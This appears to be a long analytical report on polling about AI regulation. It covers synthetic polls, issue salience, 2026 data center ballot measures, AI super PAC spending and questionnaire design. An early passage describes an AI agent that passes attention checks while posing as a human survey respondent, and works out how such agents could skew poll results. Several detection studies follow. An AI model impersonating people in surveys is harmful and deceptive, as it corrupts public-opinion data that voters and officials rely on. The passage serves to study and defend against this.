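AI may undermine the cheapest of these defences. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* about an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025) reprints the abstract. The agent passed 99.8% of attention checks, the kind of trap question that worked well in Pew's test of human respondents.

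Westwood warned that someone could easily program such agents to push poll results in a chosen direction, according to Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling* (2025). By the formula for bogus answers, if 47% of the human respondents support a bill, agents that always say yes need to make up only 6% of the sample to lift the result to 50%. To pull 70% support down to 50%, agents that always say no would have to make up 29% of the sample. Polls on close contests, such as a ballot measure or a primary, are therefore much easier to distort than the large majorities that most AI regulation polls report.

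Survey researchers disagree about whether AI agents are already posing as respondents in online panels. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish three things that they think Westwood treated as one: people who use a chatbot to help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a panel without human involvement. They argue that Westwood showed agents completing surveys, but not joining panels and remaining in them. An agent that passes an attention check still has to get past any checks the panel company makes of its device, account history and past answers. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code, which makes the result hard to test. One of the five works for Prolific, which supplies online respondents and so has a commercial stake in the question, and another used to advise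 it.

Prolific funded the best direct count of suspected AI-written answers and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably hadn't written. At a thirteenth company, the tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses. That company alone probably supplied more suspect answers than the other twelve combined, so a poll's exposure to such answers depends heavily on where the pollster buys respondents.

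More people admit to using AI than these numbers suggest. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that 34% of participants on one popular research platform said they had used AI to help with written answers. Someone who does so occasionally may not do it in a given survey, and detection may miss light editing by a chatbot. AI-written text was also more uniform and more positive than human text, which is a particular problem when pollsters use written answers to learn whether people raise worries about an AI catastrophe unprompted.

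Opt-in and probability panels differ partly because cheaters can earn much more on opt-in sites. Pew calculates that five fake accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month on those sites. Members of Pew's own probability panel take fewer than two surveys a month for an average of $11 each, so cheating would bring in about $22 a month. Low earnings wouldn't deter a campaign that was spending money to rig a poll, but the campaign would be stopped on a probability panel because it couldn't choose which addresses Pew writes to.

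Human fraud remains a large part of the problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found networks of people trading advice on getting into paid surveys and selling each other worker accounts. Much of what looked like automated answering came from people in other countries who knew little English.

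Several teams have tested defences against AI-generated survey responses. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) paired genuine answers to three real surveys with AI-generated ones. Existing detectors easily caught people who pasted in a chatbot's text, but did little better than chance against AI agents that played a consistent person throughout. Those agents still behaved differently from people across a whole questionnaire. A method that combined several of these differences raised the average detection score by 0.14 over the best existing detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

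*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found in experiments that AI agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for humans. It recommends, among other measures, telling participants clearly whether they may use AI, asking afterwards whether they did, and recording keystrokes. These measures will catch casual users more reliably than people who set out to deceive. Readers of polls about AI will find it more useful to know how the pollster recruited respondents, which company supplied them, and how many interviews the pollster threw out and why.

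### When a model answers in place of people

Some companies now use language models instead of interviews, a practice the industry calls synthetic polling or "silicon sampling". They give a model a description of a person, such as a 52-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and the model predicts how that person would answer. Repeating this for a thousand invented people produces results that look like a poll's.

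Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the strongest AI substitute for human respondents they could at Verasight, which sells interviews with real people. They drew 1,000 profiles from census data and used about 15,000 real interviews to assign each a likely party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each profile was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The results were about 2 points off on presidential approval and on which party people would back for Congress, close to the error expected from repeating a real poll. The average error across all 16 questions was 6.6 points, and the error reached 12.8 points on awareness of recent events in Venezuela.

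Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random sampling error, but these errors came from how the model represented the public. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) shows that the usual margin of error can also be misleading. When researchers treated answers simulated by GPT-3.5, an older model, as real interviews, intervals that should have contained the true figure 85% of the time did so only 3% of the time.

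The model did well on questions where party loyalty nearly determines the answer. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models rely heavily on partisan stereotypes when they simulate respondents, and that reordering the facts in a prompt could greatly change the predictions. AI regulation suits this method poorly because majorities in both parties want more of it and many people have barely thought about the details. In an earlier Verasight experiment on housing rules, the model put the wrong side ahead and produced almost no "don't know" answers. A simulated poll on preemption could similarly hide the large share of voters who have no view.

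Pew similarly found that synthetic polls estimated opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The polls also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Verasight's model made the opposite mistake on party, pulling Democrats and Republicans towards an even split. The direction of the error thus depends on how the company builds its simulation, which a customer may not be able to see.

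The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne leaves simulated poll results out of its averages because, as it explains in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"*, a source that doesn't interview real people isn't a poll. A lobbyist who cites a simulation as "what voters think" should label it a forecast.

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) interviewed 746 people, then had AI agents negotiate a budget for AI safety priorities on their behalf. Participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI system, but most preferred to take part themselves. Agents also gained influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, so the final budget didn't depend only on what people wanted.

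### Adults, registered voters and likely voters

Pollsters also have to decide whose opinion to measure. Annenberg and Pew interview adults in general, including people who can't or don't vote. Other polls cover registered voters, or likely voters, whom pollsters identify from stated intentions, past turnout or both. Legislators may care most about people who vote, but many people say they voted when they didn't. A voter file helps because it records who registered and who turned out, though not how they voted.

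Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) surveyed 2,840 people whose voter registration the firm had confirmed in commercial voter files. Of these, 57% wanted significant government regulation of AI, 34% some and 9% minimal. The share wanting significant regulation was 50% among those who did not vote in the 2024 general election, 59% among those who did, and 71% among those who voted in the 2024 primaries.

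Primary voters were also less likely to say that the companies developing AI should be mainly responsible for its safety (37%, against 46% of people who hadn't voted in a primary). Verasight concludes that polls of the general public may understate the pressure on politicians. That is plausible for a legislator who fears a primary challenge, but the effect is small in a general election, where leaving out non-voters raises support only from 57% to 59%. The gaps may partly reflect age, because primary voters tend to be older, and older voters favored AI regulation more in Fox's May poll.

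Pew's experiment showed that matching respondents to records can remove genuine ones, so Verasight's sample of confirmed registered voters may miss voters whose records are out of date. The sample also excludes unregistered adults, so it can't show how far their views on AI differ from those of voters.

Based on Verasight's figures, the surplus of voters on probability panels probably has only a small effect on measured support. If a panel overstates turnout by 9 points, and voters are 9 points more likely than non-voters to want significant regulation, the panel overstates support by about 0.8 points. Limiting a sample to likely voters may not change much either, since AIPI's polls on SB 1047 gave almost the same result with and without that limit.

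## Does AI regulation decide how people vote?

Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI regulated. Legislators also want to know how many of them would vote against a politician who disagreed, which depends on the issue's salience, or how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. AI regulation seems to have decided very few votes in the November 2026 elections, although many people voted to keep data centers out of their communities.

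### How pollsters measure salience

The polling firm Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, then sorts the answers into categories. AI had no category of its own in the seven surveys from March to September 2026. The closest category was "advancement of computers/technology", which 1% mentioned in April, August and September and less than 1% in the other four months. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

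An open-ended question is a hard test because people have to think of AI unprompted, and most of them name only one problem. Worries about AI can also be counted under other categories, since someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot may just say "jobs".

Other pollsters show people a list of issues. Navigator Research asks which five the president and Congress should focus on. The share picking AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, the largest rise of any issue that year.

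| Issue | Named as the most important problem (Gallup, September 2026) | Picked among the top five priorities (Navigator Research, October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation and cost of living | 13% | 61% |
| Economy | 11% | 44% (with jobs) |
| Healthcare | 3% | 41% |
| Crime | 1% | about 21% |
| Taxes | 1% | about 21% |
| AI (for Gallup, computers and technology) | 1% | 21% |

The two polls rank AI similarly, level with crime and taxes and far behind the cost of living, so most of the gap between 1% and 21% comes from the format. A campaigner who cites the 21% without mentioning that people had five choices makes AI sound like the main concern of a fifth of the country.

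A post-election poll, such as the Cygnal one in which Mills reports AI at 1%, asks people why they voted as they did. This format has its own bias, because a voter may care a lot about AI and still not mention it if both candidates had similar views on it or neither talked about it. A voter who blamed data centers for a higher power bill would probably have chosen the cost of living as their reason.

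A much higher number also circulated after the election. *Tech Insider* (2026), a news item from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has a headline in which 56% "cite AI" in their vote, but it gives no question or sample. A poll could legitimately get such a result by asking whether AI was one of several factors, but the 56% isn't reliable enough to repeat without knowing the question behind it.

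### The data center votes

Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, counted 41 local contests about data centers held on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) breaks them down by type.

| Type of measure | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full bans on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial bans, such as bans on large data centers only | 12 | Approved |
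| Six-month moratoriums | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter-approval rules and a financial guarantee | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statements in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning and other steps towards allowing data centers | 6 | Rejected |
| Review requirement for some developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Rejected |

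Voters had also favored limits in all six local contests held earlier in 2026. The lobbying firm Duane Morris Government Strategies calls November's contests the largest wave of such votes on record (Montminy, 2026, *Data Centers on the Ballot*).

The wording of the measures is unlikely to explain the results. If voters had simply tended to say yes, they would have approved everything, but they approved 27 limits on data centers and rejected 13 measures that favored them. The opposition was not partisan either. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes for restrictions.

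However, Ohio held 21 of the 41 contests, and four of those were about rezoning in one town, Wilmington. Some contests were also one-sided. Monterey Park, California, voted for a ban that had no formal opposition, according to the magazine Governing, because the developer had already withdrawn and said it wouldn't take part in the ballot campaign.

Local concerns explain much of the opposition to data centers. Residents of Monterey Park complained about noise, air pollution and electricity rates. Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Opponents Trying to Use the Ballot* reports that people gathering signatures in several cities had the same concerns and also worried about water use. People could object to a steelworks for the same reasons, so this opposition isn't necessarily about AI.

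None of the 41 measures dealt with whether AI developers should test their models, submit to audits or pay for catastrophic harm. Voters may oppose a noisy data center next door even if they dislike all regulation, or welcome its tax revenue even if they want strict safety rules. Banning a data center in Ohio also doesn't make any AI model safer, since the developer can build in another state.

Votes on data centers are probably still connected in some way to views on AI. Persily argued that broader anxieties about AI affected how people saw data centers. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether they would expand surveillance. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, voters were more willing to accept a local data center if it came with AI guardrails. None of this shows how many people who voted for a ban also wanted safety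 rules for advanced AI.

Statewide ballots offer even less evidence. *Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) lists abortion, guns, redistricting and wealth taxes among the topics of the cycle's 146 statewide measures, but doesn't list AI. Campaigners in Ohio had proposed a statewide ban on data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures*, but all the Ohio measures in the November count were local.

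### How candidates backed by AI money did

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of it came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, supports Democrats through Think Big and Republicans through American Mission. Public First, the network around Public First Action, supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through Defending Our Values.

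| Race | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | – | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida 25th District, House | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
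| Montana 1st District, House | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |

The South Carolina figure includes money from Building the Future, a super PAC that promotes data centers.

Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that after the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The table doesn't support that. Three of the four Republicans lost. One of them, in Florida, had Public First's backing and lost to the only Democrat, who was backed by the industry's network, Leading the Future. Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either network lost, so a candidate's party predicted these results better than the sponsor's position on AI.

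Bores's loss in the New York primary doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation. Every candidate was a Democrat, so party didn't affect the choice, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted AI rules could have chosen either him or Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The two networks spent more than $20 million on opposing sides of the race, and $15 million in support wasn't enough for Bores to win.

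Few of the remaining races could have tested whether AI regulation decides how people vote. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that the AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future, which launched with about $100 million, spent around $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

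A super PAC can achieve a high win rate by spending in safe seats. After the 2024 election, Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, cited a 91% win rate as proof that "the voters last year were clear". A spokesman later told a newsletter that the Fairshake network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Such a win rate mainly shows how well a committee can pick favorites, so officials can ask any AI super PAC for its record in close races alone.

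Even a close race is weak evidence of voters' views on AI if they never heard about the issue. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad from Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". People who voted for either candidate after seeing those ads weren't expressing a view on AI.

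### Did AI hurt the Republicans?

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centers helped the Democrats win. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) made a similar claim, based on Newsweek's rating of every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters, and concluded that the lawmakers most enthusiastic about AI were the most likely to lose.

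Newsweek doesn't make the comparison needed to support that conclusion. Thirteen out of 15 is 87%, which would be strong evidence if half of the Republicans who kept their seats were boosters, but no evidence if 87% of them were. Newsweek also wrongly gives two boosters among five defeated senators as 60%. The figure is 40% unless Graham counts as a third booster because of the donations she received.

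In Newsweek's ratings, the parties differed most clearly on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security. In a year when Republicans lost heavily, any position that most Republicans share will look like a losing position.

Grossmann (2026) found in *Turnout and the uniform partisan swing* that Democrats gained nearly everywhere and that few politicians did much better or worse than their party. According to Bonatesta, Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats by 5 November, and Republicans had not gained members in a single chamber. If support for AI had lost a Republican many votes, that candidate should have done clearly worse than Republicans elsewhere.

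Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, said that Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had both grown more sceptical of data centers as the election approached, but Abbott, a Republican, lost and Shapiro, a Democrat, won.

Voters also cited other issues when explaining their choices. Associated Press' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump’s economic policies* (2026) attributes Republican losses to rising prices. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) describes most voters in the same 50-state survey as exhausted by Trump. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) found that Democratic voters were united against Trump but disagreed about which issues mattered most.

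Data centers may still have affected votes through the cost of living. Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on ads against data centers, according to Newsweek, and Annie Andrews called Graham, her opponent, "Data Center Darline". The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh told Newsweek that voters saw builders getting tax breaks while their own electric bills rose. An effect is most likely in South Carolina, since AI groups spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race and Andrews made an issue of that spending. To detect an effect there, an analyst would have to compare Graham's result with those of other Republicans on the same ballot.

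Cygnal's 1% puts a rough limit on the direct effect. If 1% of voters in each race in the table had switched from one candidate to the other because of AI, the winner's lead would have changed by two points, and the smallest lead in the four general elections was 4.4 points, in South Carolina. The 1% is a national figure, so the share may have been higher in a state where the ads were about data centers. But those ads linked data centers to the president and to household bills, so votes they won wouldn't be votes for AI safety regulation.

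### Is support broad but shallow?

Large majorities choose the pro-regulation answer in polls, but almost nobody treats AI as a main reason for their vote. These results suggest that a legislator who opposes a safety bill has little to fear from the public.

A small, determined group can outweigh a large majority. Suppose 70% of voters want a bill and 20% oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who opposes the bill loses 0.7% of the vote. If four opponents in 100 would do so, a legislator who supports it loses 0.8%, so siding with the 20% is slightly safer. In practice, few ordinary voters oppose AI rules, and polls don't show strong feelings among those who do. The determined opponents are mostly companies and investors, who can offer money rather than votes.

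Advocates of regulation can reply that almost no regulation ranks high when surveys ask an open question about the country's top problem. In Gallup's September survey, 1% named the environment, 1% named abortion, fewer than 1% named guns, and Social Security didn't register. A senator who tried to cut Social Security would still lose support. People rarely name something as the top problem while it seems secure, but they may still punish a politician who threatens it.

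The comparison with Social Security is limited because hardly anyone would notice if a bill on AI testing failed, while millions of people would notice a smaller payment. Data centers are the better parallel, because people with no previous interest in the subject organised and voted once a developer planned to build nearby. Rules for advanced AI may not produce a similar reaction until something visibly goes wrong.

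Cygnal's poll also shows that voters can want action on an issue that didn't decide their vote. When the firm asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. That makes AI a popular target for legislators already in office, even if the issue decides few elections.

Salience can also change quickly. In December 2006, 16% of Americans named an economic problem in Gallup's survey. By February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% did. AI has risen much less on Navigator Research's list, but its rise has sped up. It gained four points in the eight months to August and ten in the next two, when warnings about rogue AI agents were in the news. The share of people wanting more regulation rose only six points over the whole ten months, so the news seems to have made AI more important to people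 who already wanted rules, rather than persuading many others to want them.

Navigator's 21%, however, measures the priority people give to AI, not to regulating it. Some of the people in that 21% may want the president to help American companies beat China. When Navigator asked for people's top two concerns about AI, 44% chose a category that combined cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the poll doesn't show how many of them fear scams and how many fear a catastrophe.

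Salience can also fall as fast as it rises. Mentions of the economy in Gallup's survey dropped from 39% to 21% between November and December 2015, after the terrorist attacks in Paris, and were back at 39% by February. The economy probably mattered to people as much as before, but they had something more urgent to name. AI's gains since August coincided with alarming news, so a legislator has reason to wait for several months of polling during quieter news before treating them as lasting.

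## How should a poll on AI risk be designed?

Most of the errors that distort AI polls enter at the design stage, where a pollster can prevent them cheaply.

### From the policy to the published results

A pollster first has to decide exactly which policy the poll is about. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, which briefed people before asking their opinion, 79% favored requiring AI programs to pass a test before general use. The proposal covered software that decides on loans, hiring and medical claims, so the result is weak evidence of support for testing the most advanced models, though a campaigner could easily quote it as such. The Program's *The National Common Ground* reports that 77% favored a treaty to regulate "large-scale AI programs", a term the published question doesn't define. A useful question on AI safety regulation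 specifies which systems the rule covers, who tests them, what they are tested for, and what happens to a system that fails.

Respondents also need to know the current rules, or they may think the alternative to a new law is no checks at all. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Executive Order 14409 has the government ask developers of designated models for up to 30 days' access before release. These rules change quickly. Stanford's participants discussed Colorado's AI law in October 2025, and according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), the state has since replaced it with a narrower one.

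The next step is to agree on the wording with opponents, as AIPI did with Dean Ball in 2024. Opponents should also choose the arguments for their side, because outsiders often pick weak ones. In the Maryland survey, 60% found it a convincing argument against testing that it would cost money and hurt innovation, but 69% were convinced by the argument that federal officials could insert their own bias into the tests. A pollster who mentions only innovation would probably leave out the stronger objection.

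Randomising the order of options and arguments removes another source of error. In an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), people who compared pairs of AI rules chose the one listed first 55.8% of the time. The contents of each rule were random, so this preference couldn't favour any policy. A poll that always lists the regulation option first could overstate support for regulation.

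Randomising the wording itself takes a larger sample than most AI polls have. The number of respondents needed for each wording is roughly:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p) \times D}{d^2}$$

Here *p* is the level of support, *d* the difference the pollster wants to detect, and *D* the design effect from weighting. The 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With support near 70% and the design effect of Annenberg's first 2026 survey (1.68), detecting a 5-point difference takes about 2,200 people per wording. A poll that splits 1,000 people evenly between two wordings can reliably detect only differences of 10 points or more.

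A poll should describe a policy's downsides concretely enough for people to weigh them. When the Program for Public Consultation asked about paid family leave, it told respondents that the payroll tax would cost a worker earning $50,000 about $100 a year, and 72% still favored the plan. The AI question in Swartz mentions possibly ceding the lead to China, which is a real downside, but respondents can't measure it.

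A poll should also let people say they have no opinion. In the Maryland survey, 31% had read or heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, yet the results show 0% giving no answer on the testing proposal. The briefing may have given those people a view, but a "not sure" option would have shown how many still lacked one. A separate question about how much the issue matters to people distinguishes firm opinions from passing ones.

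A probability panel is the safer choice of sample, especially since opt-in panels seem to attract people who use AI more. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) notes that some people lack reliable internet access or are uncomfortable with computers, and that telephone interviewers can help people through hard questions. These are reasons to offer a telephone option in a poll about AI, though it costs more.

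Before interviewing starts, the pollster should publish an analysis plan that names the headline question, the subgroups and the treatment of "not sure" answers. AIPI and Ball's three questions on SB 1047 gave different margins, and a plan would have settled in advance which one to headline. Lundgren and Tallberg registered eight predictions before their study. They predicted, for example, that left-leaning people would prefer government regulation more strongly than right-leaning people, and they reported that this prediction failed. They also labelled three later analyses as exploratory.

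The pollster should publish every question, including those with results the sponsor dislikes. Otherwise a sponsor can ask about a rule in six ways and release only the most favorable result.

### A model questionnaire

These five questions apply the procedure to mandatory testing of advanced AI. Respondents would get them in this order.

1. Which two of these issues would you most like Congress to deal with in the next year? (Ten issues in random order, one of them "safety rules for advanced AI", followed by "none of these" and "not sure".)
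2. What comes to mind when you think about the most advanced AI systems? (People answer in their own words.)
3. This question is about AI systems that cost more than $100 million to train. The federal government now asks the makers of some of these systems for up to 30 days' access before release. Under a proposed law, testers approved by the government would check every such system for serious dangers, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside human control. Companies could not release a system that failed. Americans would wait about one month longer (for half of the sample, one year longer) for the benefits of each new system, such as better medical tools. Supporters say that companies racing each other cut corners on safety. Opponents say that officials would gain too much power over AI. Do you favor this law, oppose it, or not know enough to say?
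4. Which comes closest to your view? Companies should stop building more powerful systems for now; the law should require tests before release; the government should ask for access, as it does now; companies should decide for themselves; not sure.
5. How much would a candidate's position on this law affect your vote for Congress? A great deal, somewhat, a little, not at all, or not sure.

The priority question comes first because any earlier mention of AI would lead more respondents to choose it. Respondents can pick only two issues, so the share who choose AI will be lower than Navigator's. The list names safety rules specifically because someone who picks "AI" might want the government to promote it.

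The open question comes before respondents read about biological weapons, so their answers show whether catastrophe is already on their minds. It uses the phrase "comes to mind" because asking what worries people would assume that something worries them. Staff who sort the answers into categories shouldn't know how each person answered the other questions.

The third question mentions the $100 million threshold so that people know the law wouldn't apply to small startups. The drawback it describes is a wait for medical tools, because most Americans already want AI to slow down and would welcome a general delay. Half the sample would read that the wait is one month and the other half that it is one year, to show how quickly support falls as the wait gets longer. Both figures are placeholders, and supporters and opponents of the law would need to agree on realistic ones. Half of each group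 would read the opponents' argument first.

This question is long, and some people will skim it, so the pollster should first ask a few dozen people to explain the proposal in their own words. Opponents could object that naming biological weapons raises support. It probably does, but a vaguer phrase such as "serious dangers" would let people imagine anything from scams to extinction. The pollster could randomly assign each respondent one of the two wordings, but this would require a much larger sample.

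The fourth question includes options for people who want a halt and for those who like the current arrangement. Half of the sample would see the four positions in reverse order. The question also tests how firm earlier answers were, because someone who favored the law and then prefers the current arrangement doesn't have a settled view. A careful pollster would report the share who supported mandatory testing both times alongside the headline figure.

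People tend to overstate how much an issue will affect their vote, so the pollster should compare answers to the last question with the priorities people named at the start. The pollster should also report the results for supporters and opponents side by side, so that a legislator can see which group feels more strongly.

### Choice experiments

A single question about a policy measures support for the whole package, so it can't show which parts people like. Researchers can measure support for each part with a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of policies whose features vary at random. If people choose policies with government testers more often than otherwise similar policies with company testers, the difference in testers must be the reason.

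Lundgren and Tallberg ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The eight possible proposals varied by goal (protecting people from AI harms or promoting innovation), author (governments or technology firms) and level (national or international). For each of three subjects (AI in the workplace, policing and warfare), people read a balanced introduction and then saw three pairs of proposals. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both.

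Respondents chose safety proposals about 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, roughly 56% to 44%. Those figures understate the preference, because some pairs contained two proposals with the same goal. A proposal could appear beside any of the seven others, three of which shared its goal. If *q* is the share of people who chose the safety proposal when the goals differed, then:

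$$0.56 = \tfrac{3}{7}(0.5) + \tfrac{4}{7}\,q$$

This gives a *q* of about 0.60. A 60–40 split is much narrower than Fox's 80% to 19% for putting the public interest before innovation, partly because the other two features also affected each choice. Preferences for safety were also stronger in Britain, Germany and the United States than in the seven-country average. Careless answers probably pulled the figure towards 50%, since only 61% of respondents passed a demanding attention check.

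Preferences on the other two features were about a quarter as strong. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred that governments rather than firms make the rules, while Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, which matches Fox's nearly even split on international coordination.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and markets, doesn't match what Americans want. The experiment supports this conclusion about the goal of regulation and about who should write the rules. But it can't show how many people want no new rules, because respondents had to choose between two regulations each time. The separate finding of strong support for regulation relies on an agree/disagree statement, so acquiescence (people's tendency to agree with a statement whatever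 it says) probably inflates it.

A choice experiment on AI safety regulation could vary which models the law covers, who tests them, the penalty for failure and the length of any delay. Researchers could then estimate how much delay people would accept. If independent testing raised a proposal's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and each month of delay lowered it by 1, people would, on average, accept about six months' delay to have independent testers.

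### Policymaking simulations

The Program for Public Consultation calls its 2025 survey a policymaking simulation because respondents work through a decision much as a legislator might. The survey took about 20 minutes. For the testing proposal, respondents read how it would work and rated five arguments for it and five against. They then scored its acceptability from 0 to 10 and said whether they favored or opposed it.

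Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each opposing one convincing, so many people saw merit on both sides. In the end, 79% favored the proposal, but only 70% scored it above 5, the score for "just tolerable". At least 9 points of the 79% therefore came from people who found it tolerable at best.

The Program for Public Consultation has also asked about several of the same policies in short questions without a briefing. Comparing the two sets of results shows how much the briefing might matter.

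| Proposal | Short question, February 2026 | After briefing and arguments, 2024 | After briefing and arguments, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test AI that makes major decisions about people before use | 78% | 81% | 79% |
| Audit such AI when already in use | 74% | 77% | 78% |
| Create a federal AI agency | 80% | 74% | – |
| Seek a treaty on large-scale AI | 77% | 77% | – |
| Renew larger health-insurance subsidies | 81% | 67% | – |

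Support for the AI proposals barely differed between the short questions and the briefings, except that Republican support for the agency was 79% with the short question and 68% after the briefing. The drop in support for health-insurance subsidies suggests that briefings can reveal soft support. These comparisons are only suggestive because the surveys took place up to two years apart and often used different wording. A pollster could test the effect of briefings by briefing a random half of a single sample.

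The simulation had some flaws. Its description of the testing proposal made a comparison to drug testing that favors regulation, although one opposing argument disputed the comparison. Each supporting argument also came before the opposing one in the published questionnaire. Unlike Fox's question, the treaty question didn't offer the alternative of acting independently, which probably explains much of the gap between 77% support for a treaty and 51% for international coordination. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found similarly high support for the treaty, from 70% to 84%, in every competitive state and district it surveyed, but it used the same short question.

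### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin of Stanford began developing deliberative polls in the late 1980s and held the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* describes the usual steps. Participants answer a survey, receive a briefing document with short videos, and discuss the proposals in small groups. The groups draft questions for experts who disagree with each other, and everyone takes the survey again at the end.

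A control group answers both surveys without deliberating. If *D* is support among the participants and *C* is support in the control group, the effect of deliberation is:

$$(D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose support for a testing law rises from 60% to 70% among participants, but alarming news also raises it from 60% to 64% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 6 points of the 10-point increase.

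The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's 2025 deliberation on Colorado's AI law covered work, healthcare and housing. Its samples were small for drawing conclusions about the public. For a result near 50%, the margin of error is at least about 7 points for the national sample and about 14 for the Colorado sample.

AI companies have also taken part in deliberative polls on their own products. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* reports that Stanford and Meta surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about AI chatbots, before and after deliberation. Meta also supported Stanford's later Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, which the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab presented partly as a way for companies to hear considered public views. Company involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but readers should check who wrote the briefing material and chose the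 proposals, just as they would check who wrote a poll question.

### Do informed respondents still represent the public?

Critics of these methods can argue that briefing people makes them unlike the public they are supposed to represent. Voters won't spend 20 minutes rating arguments about AI audits, and legislators answer to those voters. People willing to spend a weekend discussing policy may also differ from everyone else. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this weakness of small deliberative groups a "representativeness deficit". Anthis and colleagues cite another criticism, that discussion favors people who already have status and information.

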